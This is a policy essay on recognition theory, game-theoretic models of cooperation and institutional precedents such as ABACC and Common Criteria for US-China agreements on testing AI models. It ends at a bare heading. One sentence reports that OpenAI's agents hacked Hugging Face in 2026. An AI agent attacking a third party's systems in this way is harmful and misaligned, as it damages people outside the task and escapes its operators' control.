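The German philosopher Axel Honneth has had the most influence on later theories of recognition. Honneth (1995) distinguishes three forms of recognition: care in love and friendship, legal recognition, and the approval that comes with solidarity. Each supports a different aspect of how people relate to themselves, and each has a matching form of disrespect. The scheme explains why someone who is refused a vote may feel wronged even if voting would have made no practical difference. Honneth developed it from the work of Hegel and the social psychologist George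 Herbert Mead, so the evidence behind it concerns individual people.

Such a theory may not carry over to states. Thompson (2013), in *Recognition Beyond the State*, points out that nearly all political theories of recognition study a single society and treat it as closed off from others. Hoseason (2021), in *Recognition, multiplicity and the elusive international*, describes Honneth's international claims as tentative. Honneth sees the spread of universal standards through bodies such as the United Nations as progress towards global recognition, but acknowledges that solidarity is hard to find on so abstract a scale. He gives firmer practical advice in a passage that Bartelson quotes, saying that the main way to civilise relations between countries is a sustained effort to show respect and esteem for each other's collective identity.

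States have no feelings, so a theory of recognition between them has to work through people. In Zarakol's historical account, modern states took on the task of recognising their citizens, but also draw their own authority from those citizens' recognition. She argues that this tension pushed states to seek recognition abroad, increasingly from the nineteenth century. If she is right, an insult to the country threatens its government's authority at home. A government can also exploit this link, exaggerating or inventing an insult when it wants public support.

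Reinhard Wolf, a German political scientist quoted by Bartelson, argues that states need mutual respect to exchange ideas openly and so find the most efficient solution to a common problem. This claim is easier to check. Officials who feel patronised may well say less, which would matter in talks about how to test AI models. But officials may also say little because they are protecting secrets, and in such talks that would often be the better explanation.

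Neither claim shows how often disrespect leads to war. Jonathan Renshon tested the connection statistically in *Status Deficits and War* (2016). He estimated each state's standing from the diplomats other states sent it, then compared that standing with the state's power. States with less standing than their power would suggest were more likely to start wars. This is the right kind of evidence, but an aggressive state might receive few diplomats because others already distrust it, in which case the hostility came before the low standing.

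Case studies can follow the order of events more closely. In *Identity, Insecurity, and Great Power Politics* (2010), Michelle Murray explains Germany's battleship programme before 1914 as an attempt to gain recognition as a world power. The programme is hard to explain by a desire for security alone, because it alarmed Britain and left Germany less secure. But governments sometimes misjudge what will make them secure, so this result does not prove that Germany was seeking recognition.

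### Reasons to doubt that recognition can satisfy anyone

In *Bound by Recognition* (2003), the American political theorist Patchen Markell doubts that more respect would cure conflicts caused by disrespect. Hoseason explains that, for Markell, someone who demands recognition wants to know clearly who they are and to have others confirm it. But people find out who they are partly through what they do, and they cannot control what their actions lead to or how others respond, so nobody can give them the security they want. Zarakol quotes Markell's conclusion that the desire behind the struggle for recognition is "impossible to fulfill".

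If the Japanese proposal had passed, for example, it would not have settled how Americans would regard Japan ten years later. Markell's alternative is a "politics of acknowledgement", in which people accept that they depend on others and cannot fully control how others see them. Markell thinks the bondsman in Hegel's story, unlike the lord, has done this.

Markell's argument works best against a demand for complete and permanent recognition. Many governments want something more limited, such as a seat on a committee or an apology, and can be satisfied by getting it. Washington's recognition of the People's Republic in 1979 ended China's demand for that recognition, but the quarrel over Taiwan continued, and a follower of Markell might say that the grievance had simply shifted to that issue.

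In *Frustrated Sovereigns* (2018), Charlotte Epstein, Thomas Lindemann and Ole Jacob Sending go further and treat misrecognition as the normal condition of states. Sovereignty is supposed to give states complete control over their own affairs, but they depend on each other too much to have it. Even a great power is therefore never recognised as it wants to be, and its frustration drives it to act. Hoseason quotes their claim that this is a "structural impossibility".

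This would explain why powerful states, which have the most standing, still complain about a lack of respect. It explains much less about when they fight. If all states are always frustrated, frustration cannot explain why Japan signed the naval treaty in 1922 and abandoned it in 1934. Hoseason adds that many struggles for recognition end in neither victory nor death. Institutions can sustain these struggles for years without either outcome, as the naval treaty did.

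Other critics worry that recognition reinforces the differences it is meant to overcome. Bartelson cites Brian Greenhill's expectation that groups will stay locked in conflicts over identity, and concludes that recognition is "both poison and antidote". At the Paris conference, for example, the Allied leaders awarded Japan the former German rights in the Chinese province of Shandong nineteen days after Wilson blocked the equality clause. Japan could count the award as a mark of great-power standing, but it humiliated China, which refused to sign the peace treaty.

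Hoseason's main criticism of both the hopeful and the gloomy theories is that each treats one kind of recognition as the whole, when several kinds exist side by side. Campaigners in the World Social Forum, governments defending their sovereignty and firms in a global market all recognise each other, but on different terms. China and the United States are equals on the UN Security Council, where both have a veto, but in the market for advanced chips the United States decides what China may buy. An honour granted at the UN may do nothing to settle a grievance about chips. Hoseason therefore wants scholars to study how recognition arises from contact between many different societies, without assuming that it follows a single logic. This is sensible advice about where a government should look, but it doesn't predict what the government will find.

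### The realist reply

Realists, who explain what states do mainly by power and security, suspect that talk of status is often a more respectable way of describing interests. As early as 1789, the German jurist Georg Friedrich von Martens wrote that states may give precedence to others "whose power may be dangerous or useful to them" (quoted in Bartelson). Self-interest could also shape legal recognition. Around 1900 many lawyers held that a state became a subject of international law only when others recognised it, but without shared criteria, each government could grant recognition as it suited them. To close this gap, Hersch Lauterpacht later argued that states have a duty to recognise any community that meets the legal conditions, but nobody could force them to fulfil it.

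On a realist reading of 1919, Japan's grievance gave it leverage. Wilson feared that the Japanese delegates would walk out of the conference, and Japan obtained Germany's former rights in Shandong. The delegates could have been sincerely offended and still have seen that their grievance helped them bargain.

A state's desire for status is hard to separate from its other interests because status is useful. A state that others regard as a leader gets what it wants more often without having to threaten anyone. The best evidence that a state wants status for its own sake is therefore a case in which it gives up more for status than the practical benefits are worth.

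Japan's departure from the naval treaty comes close to a case of a state leaving an arms agreement over status alone. Its navy thought it needed about 70% of American strength to win a war in the western Pacific, and the treaty allowed it 60%, so it had a military reason to want better terms. But in 1934 Japan demanded full parity, which was more than its planners said they needed. Leaving also removed the limit on the United States, which had far more industry, and by 1940 Congress had authorised a naval expansion that Japan could not match. Pride explains the demand for parity better than military need does, unless Japan asked for parity because it expected a refusal and wanted an excuse to leave.

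### Two armed rivals of similar rank

Suppose two armed states of roughly equal power accept each other's sovereignty but disagree about who should lead. The theories give different forecasts.

| View | What should happen | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A world state is inevitable | After setbacks, the rivals give up war and eventually accept a common authority over force | War grows more destructive for generations, and both remain content with deterrence |
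| Leaders' choices decide | The rivalry can end in war, a stand-off or union, depending on what people do | Very different leaders and policies keep producing the same result |
| Respect reduces conflict | Cooperation improves when the rivals treat each other as equals, even if their interests do not change | Cooperation follows power and interest and hardly responds to respect or insults |
| Recognition always disappoints | Each gain in standing brings brief satisfaction and then a new grievance | A state receives the standing it asked for and drops the subject for decades |
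| Recognition differs by setting | The rivals get on as equals in one forum while they quarrel in another | Recognition in one forum reliably improves relations in all the others |
| Status talk covers interest | The rivals exchange marks of respect for practical gains and give up claims that cost too much | A state repeatedly makes large sacrifices for standing and gets nothing else |

Wendt's prediction of a world state is the hardest to test because he sets no deadline. The claim that recognition always disappoints is also hard to test, since an observer who waits long enough can nearly always find a new grievance. Its supporters could make it testable by saying in advance how soon the grievance should appear and what it should be about.

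A fairly simple comparison could settle part of the dispute between realists and those who think respect matters. A government could offer its rival the same inspection terms twice, first as a demand and later as a joint proposal, with the two sides taking turns as chair. Realists would expect the same answer both times, provided the balance of power and the value of the deal had not changed.

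## Unequal power and the absence of a dominant state

A government can demand inspections, rather than just propose them, only if it has something its rival needs. The United States has far more of the chips used to train frontier AI than China does, and it decides who may buy the best ones. According to hegemonic stability theory, this kind of imbalance helps states cooperate because rules need a strong state to uphold them.

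### Whether rules need a dominant state

Keohane (1982), in *The demand for international regimes*, describes the theory of hegemonic stability as the view that concentrating power in one dominant state, the "hegemon", helps strong regimes develop. A regime is the set of rules and expectations that governments share in a field such as trade.

The theory generalises from two cases in which trade and finance were unusually open while one state led the world economy: Britain in the late nineteenth century and the United States in the mid-twentieth. The economist Charles Kindleberger argued that stability was a public good, meaning that everyone benefits from it, including those who don't help provide it. Each state would rather leave that to others, so no state provides it unless one is big enough to find it worthwhile alone.

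Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, distinguished a benevolent version of the theory from a coercive one. Both versions assume that the good in question is public and that states cannot act collectively, and Snidal thought the second assumption would probably fail. Suppose a common testing standard costs 12 units a year to maintain. A dominant state that gains 15 from it will pay for it alone. If that state declines until it and two others each gain 6, none will pay for the standard alone, but the three can pay 4 each and each come out 2 ahead. Snidal's models show that a hegemon's decline can leave states better off as a group and distribute the benefits more fairly.

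The historical evidence for the theory is weak. Stone, Slantchev and London (2008), in *Choosing How to Cooperate*, report that tests on trade gave mixed results and call the theory "rather thoroughly discredited". In their own model, more states generally cooperate when the leading state weakens.

Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984), the best-known account of cooperation without a hegemon, argues that a few strong states can take the hegemon's place if they can monitor each other's compliance and each makes the others' welfare depend on continuing to comply. The United States and China are few enough, but neither can monitor the other's laboratories well.

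Keohane also argues that regimes are easier to maintain than to create, and that new ones usually build on old ones. He was writing about advanced market economies, most of them American allies, which had inherited rules on trade and money from the years of American leadership. The United States and China have inherited almost no such rules for AI. The book shows that a dominant power isn't strictly necessary, but it gives less reason to expect two rivals to build a regime from scratch.

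### The repeated game

The usual model of cooperation without an enforcer is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two states decide whether to keep an agreement, such as one to test every model before release. Each gets 3 points if both comply and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

In a single round, each state does better by cheating, whatever the other does. If the game continues, each state can comply while threatening to cheat forever once it sees the other cheat. Whether the threat deters cheating depends on δ, the value a state puts on the next round as a share of the present one. A state with a δ of 0.5 values 10 units in the next round as much as 5 now.

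Let *k* be the number of rounds a cheat enjoys before the other side responds. In each of those rounds it gains 5 − 3 = 2, and in every later round it loses 3 − 1 = 2. Over the whole game,

gain = 2(1 + δ + … + δ^(k−1)) = 2(1 − δ^k)/(1 − δ)

loss = 2(δ^k + δ^(k+1) + …) = 2δ^k/(1 − δ).

Compliance holds if the loss is at least as large as the gain, which requires δ^k ≥ 1/2. With *T* for the payoff from cheating alone, *R* for joint compliance and *P* for joint cheating, the general condition is

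δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

If the other side notices cheating after one round, each state must value the next round at least 0.5 times as much as the present one. If cheating goes unseen for two rounds, the threshold rises to the square root of 0.5, or about 0.71. A leader may gain more from a secret sprint than a follower would, because it is already close to a lasting advantage. In the second row of the table, the leader's payoff for cheating alone is 7.

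| Payoff from cheating alone | Other side responds after one round | Other side responds after two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 7 | 0.67 | 0.82 |

Both states have to comply, so the agreement holds only if the more tempted one does. If both have a δ of 0.9, the follower would comply even if its cheating would go unseen for six rounds, but the leader would comply only if its cheating would go unseen for no more than three. If these payoffs are right, Beijing therefore needs to detect American cheating faster than Washington needs to detect Chinese cheating. A milder punishment also requires more patience. If the victim cheats back for only one round and then forgives, the threshold for δ in the simplest case rises from 0.5 to 0.67.

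The assumption that leaders are more tempted may be wrong. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of players chose between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and saved the cost of safety, and the winner's prize was 25 times the stake in a single round. The study attributes unsafe choices to falling behind. If governments behave like these players, the follower belongs in the second row.

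### What the game leaves out

A cheat in the game can always be punished in a later round, but a state that won a decisive lead in AI might never face punishment. Aarne and Petrie think that agreements which only verify compliance would be unstable and dangerous if governments believed that a sudden restart could win the race. Faster detection wouldn't help much in that case, because the victim still couldn't catch up.

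The payoffs may also be wrong. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to artificial superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers joint restraint even to winning alone, because the race is so dangerous. If cheating alone were worth 2 instead of 5, a state would comply even in a single round if it thought the other was at least 50% likely to do the same. If joint restraint were also worth 5 instead of 3, a 25% chance would be enough. Verification could then work even if it were far from perfect. But this depends on what governments believe, and Scott Bessent's warning about losing the race to China doesn't suggest that he sees it as a trust dilemma.

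Conditions also change from round to round. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which both countries stop improving their models but keep adding chips. At the start, a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped, because it learns much of what it knows from the leader and has less to copy as the gap narrows. After two years of added chips, it would need only 5.74 months. As catching up gets faster, deterring a secret restart takes more monitoring, and after 18.9 months the monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out the agreement from the start. These figures illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts.

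In Gan's model, inequality helps an agreement last. A follower six months behind the leader but with as many chips would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Two equal rivals would have even less time to react to each other.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed. The stable outcome is racing when the risk of disaster is low and restraint when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either can persist, so two rivals may race simply because each expects the other to. Restraint is harder to sustain the longer companies can hide their best models. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might apply to the United States and China.

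In this model, the leader pauses once it is too far ahead of safety research, but the follower keeps racing until it catches up, and then both hold back. This matters for the two countries' arguments about slowing down, because a follower that refuses to slow down now could still hold back later, though its refusal doesn't prove that it intends to.

The game also leaves out honest mistakes and rivalry over rank. If one side wrongly concludes that the other cheated, permanent punishment destroys an agreement that both were keeping. Keohane notes that governments may refuse a deal that benefits both because it helps the other side more.

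### How far ahead the United States is

Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI data centres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, based partly on satellite images of its cooling equipment. The world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times that capacity, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, but Colossus 2 will grow too.

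Chips, rather than electricity, hold China back. Xataka reports that Nvidia's newest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient as Huawei's, so a Chinese site with the same power supply would do only 40% as much computing. Huawei also lacks enough high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

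The American lead over China is much smaller in models than in computing power. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the United States has 16 times as much computing power for training but that its models are only about 6.5 months ahead. The institute thinks the lead would be 13 months if Chinese laboratories didn't train on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation. The 13-month figure is speculative, since nobody has observed that situation, and it comes from an institute that favours tighter controls. But even that figure implies that a huge advantage in chips gives a lead of only about a year.

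American officials have accused Moonshot of distillation, and others accuse it of training on restricted American chips in third countries. China's embassy called the charges entirely unfounded. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, said in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies had built their latest models with Nvidia chips that the United States bars from export to China. Outsiders cannot easily settle either charge. One model may resemble another because its developer copied it or because both learned from the same text. American companies hold the access logs that might prove copying, Chinese companies hold the training records, and no court can make both sides produce them.

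Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy, said on the Trivium China Podcast that Beijing has begun to argue that a ban on distillation would itself be an unfair trade practice and a sign of American "technological hegemony". This argument is about whether copying is wrong, so Beijing can make it without admitting or denying that Chinese companies did it.

China leads in open-weight models. According to the podcast, about 70% of the modified models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, are built on Chinese originals. Hugging Face turned to a Chinese model when OpenAI's agents hacked it in the summer of 2026. Its chief executive told the UN Security Council that safeguards on closed American models had blocked his team's attempts to use them in its defence (Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Washington can restrict Chinese open-weight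 models at home, and policymakers have discussed doing so, but it can't remove copies already downloaded elsewhere.

The United States can therefore make Chinese training slower and more expensive, but that doesn't make it dominant over China, which can retaliate. In October 2025 China announced that it would require licences even for some foreign-made goods containing small amounts of its rare earths, metals that electronics makers need. It suspended the rule weeks later as part of a trade truce.

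### The case each government makes

On 16 November 2026, days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls. The existing controls did not cover the computing power that Chinese companies had been renting from data centres in other countries. Singh cites an Institute for Progress estimate that such rentals could make up a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026.

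The new BIS rule requires chip sellers to get a licence to supply a data centre anywhere that will give Chinese companies more than the computing power of about 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence.

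The department said the rule stops companies from getting around existing controls (ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access*, 2026). John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said the rule would strengthen national security and help the United States keep its lead in AI (National Herald's *US tightens AI chip curbs to block China’s remote access*).

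Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes the fullest argument that the lead is a safeguard. He reasons that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that haven't slowed will overtake them, so a larger lead leaves more room for caution. Gan's model supports part of this argument, because in it a leader further ahead can pause longer before a rival catches up.

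Zilan Qian of the research organisation GovAI asked people in Washington how large a lead the US would need before slowing down. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that none had a clear answer, and that the implicit one seemed to be "the larger, the better". Qian thinks Americans who fear losing the race seize on Chinese strengths, such as abundant electricity, that matter little without chips. If the required lead is never stated, it can always be raised, so the argument for a larger lead can justify racing indefinitely. The government could answer this objection by naming the lead at which it would slow down, but the Trump administration has rejected slowing down on the grounds that China won't.

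China has also rejected a coordinated slowdown. Its state newspaper China Daily called Amodei's proposal a "self-serving bid for profit". Schaefer thinks Beijing takes AI risk seriously and plans a good deal of regulation, but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. A government that is behind can object that a freeze would make its disadvantage permanent. The Washington Naval Treaty put Japan in a similar position.

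Beijing objects to the chip rule on grounds of respect and reciprocity as well as money. For years, Xi has put "mutual respect" first among the principles for relations with Washington. The foreign ministry called the new rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" that interferes in China's trade with other countries (Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*). The commerce ministry said the rule went against understandings between the two leaders, threatened countermeasures and asked for a return to consultation (The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*). When reporters asked on 23 November about Trump's wish to sell China only less advanced chips, the foreign ministry repeated its objections.

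The complaint about consultation is partly justified, because Washington was asking China to discuss AI safety as a partner while unilaterally changing the terms of China's access to computing power. But no country owes a rival its best chips, and China's own rare earth rule also regulated other countries' trade. China would have a stronger claim to reciprocity if it offered something in return, such as inspections of the data centres where it used the chips.

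### The 2022 audit agreement

In one field, auditing, the United States did have the power to set China's standard, judge its compliance and enforce the result. Since 2002, US law has required auditors of companies listed on US exchanges to accept inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the audit regulator. China resisted for years, partly because audit papers might contain state secrets. By 2021, mainland China and Hong Kong were the only places where the board could not inspect fully.

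In April 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, disclosed that staff had invented about $300 million in sales. That December the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act became law. It required American exchanges to stop trading a company's shares if the board could not inspect the company's auditor for three years in a row. About 200 Chinese companies were at risk of losing their listings.

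On 26 August 2022 the board signed an agreement with China's securities regulator and finance ministry, which the two sides described differently. The American board said that it alone would choose which firms and audits to inspect, and that it would see complete papers and interview the staff involved. The Chinese regulator stressed that the terms bound both sides equally and that each could inspect auditors in the other's territory. It also said that the Americans would get the papers through Chinese authorities and that Chinese officials would take part in the interviews. China's right to inspect auditors in the United States mattered little in practice, because few American firms audit companies listed in China.

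More than 30 American inspectors then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong, and on 15 December the board announced that it had obtained complete access. A threat had given the United States information it had requested for years without success. In May 2023 the board reported serious deficiencies in all four of the audits it inspected at KPMG's mainland firm and in three of four at PwC's Hong Kong firm.

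### Recognition or submission

The agreement gave China some status recognition, because it treated Chinese regulators as official partners and gave them a matching right on paper. It did not provide test recognition, since the American board dropped none of its own inspections. China may also have submitted, depending on how free it was to refuse.

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never interferes, because the master could do so at any time. In his view, interference does not make someone unfree if they control it. For example, if you give a friend the key to your drinks cabinet and ask her to return it only at a day's notice, you control the interference when she refuses to return it sooner. In *A republican law of peoples*, Pettit applies this ideal of freedom to relations between peoples, holding that states should be free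 of domination by other states and by international bodies.

By this standard, the United States had dominating power over Chinese companies' access to its markets, and China had no say in how that power was used. Congress wrote the rule, an American board decided whether China had met it, and American exchanges would have carried out the penalty. Two weeks after the board declared itself satisfied, Congress shortened the period before a trading ban from three years to two.

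But China could leave, although leaving had disadvantages. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would withdraw their shares from New York. Others could have moved to Hong Kong. The United States was also setting conditions for its own market, which most people would think it entitled to do. Keohane points out that a state can formally join a regime voluntarily when a stronger one has already restricted its choices. During and after the Second World War, for instance, Washington controlled the level of Britain's financial reserves, which made American plans harder to resist. The audit agreement was a milder case, because China submitted in a narrow field where leaving was a realistic option, and it negotiated a text that let it describe the result as equal.

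Pettit's theory may not protect China, since it grants a claim to freedom from domination only to states that represent their people. *The Domination of States* rejects that limit, arguing that whoever dominates a state also dominates its people, including in their basic power to decide how to organise themselves. That argument seems right for AI inspections. If Washington could dictate which models China may run, Chinese citizens would lose any chance of deciding the matter, however little say they have now.

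The audit agreement would be difficult to repeat with chips. Washington gave up little by allowing Chinese companies to stay on American exchanges, whereas chips would give China the capability that Washington fears. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Inspectors would also see much more sensitive secrets than those in audit papers. China could keep five companies' papers from inspectors by delisting the companies, but an AI agreement that let it withdraw its most sensitive laboratories would not cover the models that matter most.

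### Third countries

The November rule treats five countries as likely routes for diverting chips to China. The Commerce Department also said that it would watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and that it could respond with import restrictions. A week earlier, Malaysia's trade minister had said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Malaysia is much closer than China to being dominated in Pettit's sense, because it can neither make the chips nor retaliate effectively.

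China has tried to win over such countries. In July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Roytburg reports that Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council that governments must not use safety measures to deny other countries technology. Pakistan was plainly referring to American chip controls, but its objection would apply equally to a safety certificate that only the richest laboratories could afford.

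Open-weight models give smaller countries some protection, because no foreign government can revoke a copy running on their own computers. Competition between the two powers helps too, since a country that dislikes one supplier's terms can turn to the other.

An agreement between Washington and Beijing could remove that choice. If they accepted each other's tests and sold chips or models only to countries that did the same, they would together dominate everyone else, though neither dominated the other. Keohane warns that regimes can be valuable to their members and still harm outsiders. Smaller countries would also be safer if the agreement stopped a pathogen or a runaway model, so they have good reason to want one and to seek a say in the tests before the two powers settle them.

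## Institutions that could make recognition reliable

If Washington and Beijing agreed to accept each other's tests, some body would have to run the arrangement, and neither government would take orders from it. It would need rules that both had accepted beforehand, especially for disagreements. Its work comes down to five tasks:

1. Agree on a test method, including the prompts, the number of attempts and the score that counts as failing.
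2. Decide which laboratories may run the test, and drop those that do it badly.
3. Let each side watch the other's tests or repeat some of them.
4. Handle disputes, including what a contested result is worth while the two sides argue.
5. Suspend recognition of one laboratory, or for one danger, without ending the rest of the cooperation.

The rules for suspending recognition need the most care. If a government can punish cheating only by ending the whole agreement, it will hesitate to do so over a single bad test, and a state that cheats can count on that hesitation. But if a government can suspend recognition without consequence, it can use suspension to gain an advantage in an unrelated trade dispute, such as one over soybeans.

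Neither government has an office that could do all this work. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries. Few officials have both the expertise to test a model and the authority to hold it back. A joint body would have the same gap unless each side sent some officials with the expertise and others with the authority.

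### Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

Argentina and Brazil both had military governments for much of the 1970s, and both developed nuclear technology outside international inspection. Each distrusted the other's intentions. Since 1991 they have checked each other through the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), still the only nuclear inspectorate that two countries run together. Each country's experts inspect the other's sites.

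In *ABACC to the future*, Dunlap (2022) puts ABACC's budget at about $5 million a year, which Argentina and Brazil share equally. That is half of what the American AI testing centre receives. The inspectors keep their ordinary jobs at nuclear sites and work for ABACC only during missions, so they know the machinery well. Senior posts come in pairs, and the governing commission has two Argentines and two Brazilians. ABACC has no laboratories of its own, so Argentine scientists may analyse a Brazilian sample. In 2025 ABACC had 98 inspectors, carried out 119 inspections and had 75 facilities under its control.

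Inspectors first compare the operator's accounts with the country's reports, then count and weigh material, take samples, and check seals and camera recordings. They write down their own conclusions before headquarters evaluates the inspection. If a discrepancy remains, the secretariat reports it to the commission, which informs the country concerned. Marzo, Maceiras and colleagues (2021), in *30 years of ABACC*, explain that a country that has broken the agreement must then put things right. Nobody can force it to do so, and the treaty's remedy for a serious violation is to let the other country suspend or leave the agreement.

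A commission with two members from each side could easily deadlock over an accusation, so it helps that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, also inspects. The IAEA's *Agreement between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil* entered into force in March 1994 and has four parties, the two countries and the two inspectorates. The inspectorates share equipment and try not to duplicate work, but the IAEA makes its own measurements and reaches its own conclusions. If Argentina and Brazil covered for each other, or one bullied the other into silence, the IAEA could report it to the UN Security Council.

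The system has also survived a dispute about secrets. In 2004 Brazil refused to let the IAEA fully see the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant and hid them behind panels, saying it had to protect its technology. After months of argument, the IAEA accepted an inspection method that relied on the pipes and valves around the centrifuges.

Mutual inspections between Argentina and Brazil depended on better relations as well as a good design. In 1977 Paul Findley, an American congressman, proposed mutual nuclear inspections to both governments. Argentina liked the idea, but Brazilian officials dismissed it as the initiative of an individual citizen. The two countries adopted a similar system 14 years later, and *“A verification cotton” between crystals* (2025) traces what changed in between. In 1974 Brazil's president had written on a memorandum that nuclear cooperation must wait until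 the two countries had resolved other disputes, including one over hydroelectric dams on the Paraná river. They settled the dam dispute in 1979, and Brazil quietly helped Argentina during its 1982 war with Britain over the Falkland Islands. Argentina returned to civilian government in 1983 and Brazil in 1985. From the mid-1980s a joint technical group met every month. Nuclear Engineering International's *Agreement on Cooperation for the Development and Application of the Peaceful Uses* dates the start of reciprocal inspections to a joint declaration in November 1990, eight months before the treaty that created ABACC.

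ABACC was therefore more a result of reconciliation than a cause of it. One of its directors, Sonia Fernández Moreno, told Dunlap that trust began among engineers and spread upwards to politicians. She doubted that the model would take hold elsewhere, but her Brazilian colleague Orpet Peixoto thought parts of it might work even in the Middle East.

The nuclear inspections between Argentina and Brazil would be harder to copy for AI because by 1991 neither country was trying to build a bomb. In September 1990 Brazil's president had thrown a spadeful of lime at a planned nuclear test site in the Amazon to mark the end of the effort. The inspectors had to confirm restraint that both governments wanted to prove. Washington and Beijing each want the most capable models they can build, and they would resist inspectors sent to limit capability. But neither benefits from a public model that teaches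 amateurs to make a pathogen. On a danger like that, their interests are much closer to those of Argentina and Brazil.

### Common Criteria: certifiers assess each other

About thirty countries have a looser system of mutual checking for the security of computer products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. A 1998 arrangement commits them to recognise one another's certificates, which are based on the Common Criteria, an international standard for examining these products. The maker usually pays a licensed laboratory to examine the product, and a national certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

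There is no central inspectorate, so the certification bodies assess each other. Roughly every five years, experts from other member countries check whether a body's work applies the standard as they do. A country that wants to start issuing certificates must first let outside experts follow some of its certifications. Other members, such as Pakistan, accept certificates but do not issue them. India issues them, so on paper Pakistan recognises Indian security tests. China has adopted the standard at home but has not joined the arrangement, so countries can evidently share a method without recognising each other's results.

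The standard has seven assurance levels. At the lowest, testers mostly check that the product does what its documents say, while the highest requires mathematical proofs about the design. The level measures how thoroughly someone examined the product, not how secure it is. Members used to recognise certificates up to level four. In 2014 they cut this to level two, except for product types where they had jointly written detailed requirements that different laboratories could apply in the same way. Some European countries, which cooperate more closely, recognise higher levels for smart cards. Members have narrowed recognition where results depend more on the tester's judgement, and drawing a dangerous ability out of an AI model depends heavily on that judgement.

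A member may also refuse to recognise a certificate if it wants to use the product to protect classified information. This exception is narrow because it applies only to that use. For frontier AI, however, a national security exception would cover much of what matters most, including tests of cyber capability.

The Common Criteria arrangement has produced thousands of certificates, but certified products can still have serious flaws. In 2017 a mostly Czech team of researchers discovered that certified chips from the German maker Infineon had been generating weak encryption keys for years, despite their high-level certificates. Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates on about 760,000 identity cards that used them. Peer assessors can check whether a certifier follows the agreed method, but they will probably not notice flaws that the method misses. Two AI laboratories that assessed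 each other could likewise miss the same flaws. Certification is also too slow for AI, because each certificate covers one version of a product and an examination can take a year, by which time a developer would have replaced the model.

### Certifying countries instead of models

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues proposed examining national regulators instead of individual AI products. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards for national oversight and certify countries whose laws and enforcement met them. Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, or to sell specialised chips to those countries. Each government would keep control of its own companies. Inspectors would look mainly at regulators, so they would see fewer secrets than they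 would in a laboratory.

Aviation already works partly like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits national regulators but cannot ground an aircraft. In 2015 it found serious problems with Thailand's regulator, and Japan and South Korea then blocked new flights by Thai airlines. Thailand reorganised its regulator and re-examined its airlines, and ICAO lifted its public warning in 2017. Each country decided for itself which flights to allow, so the penalty did not depend on a higher authority.

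Large countries have less to fear from such audits. In 2016, the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, gave the United States its lowest rating for failing to record who really owns companies, and the United States took until 2024 to raise it. Pakistan spent four years on the task force's public list of countries under increased monitoring. The United States was never listed, partly because it did well on other standards.

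A trade penalty would be very hard to use against the United States or China. Chinese factories increasingly use AI to make goods sold worldwide, and a country that refused them all would badly hurt itself. Threatening to withhold chips would add little, because Washington already keeps its best ones from China. Washington could offer to sell China those chips in return for certification, but Sheehan warns against trading chips for safety. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the experts China sent to the 2024 talks in Geneva already hoped to get the export controls lifted.

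The proposal covers only civilian AI, although an army and a bank can use the same model. Certifying a country also does little to show that any one model is safe, since a competent regulator can still miss a dangerous one. If both powers backed the scheme, it would probably work on a country such as Malaysia, but smaller countries might see that as a reason to oppose it.

### Singapore, Shanghai and the United Nations

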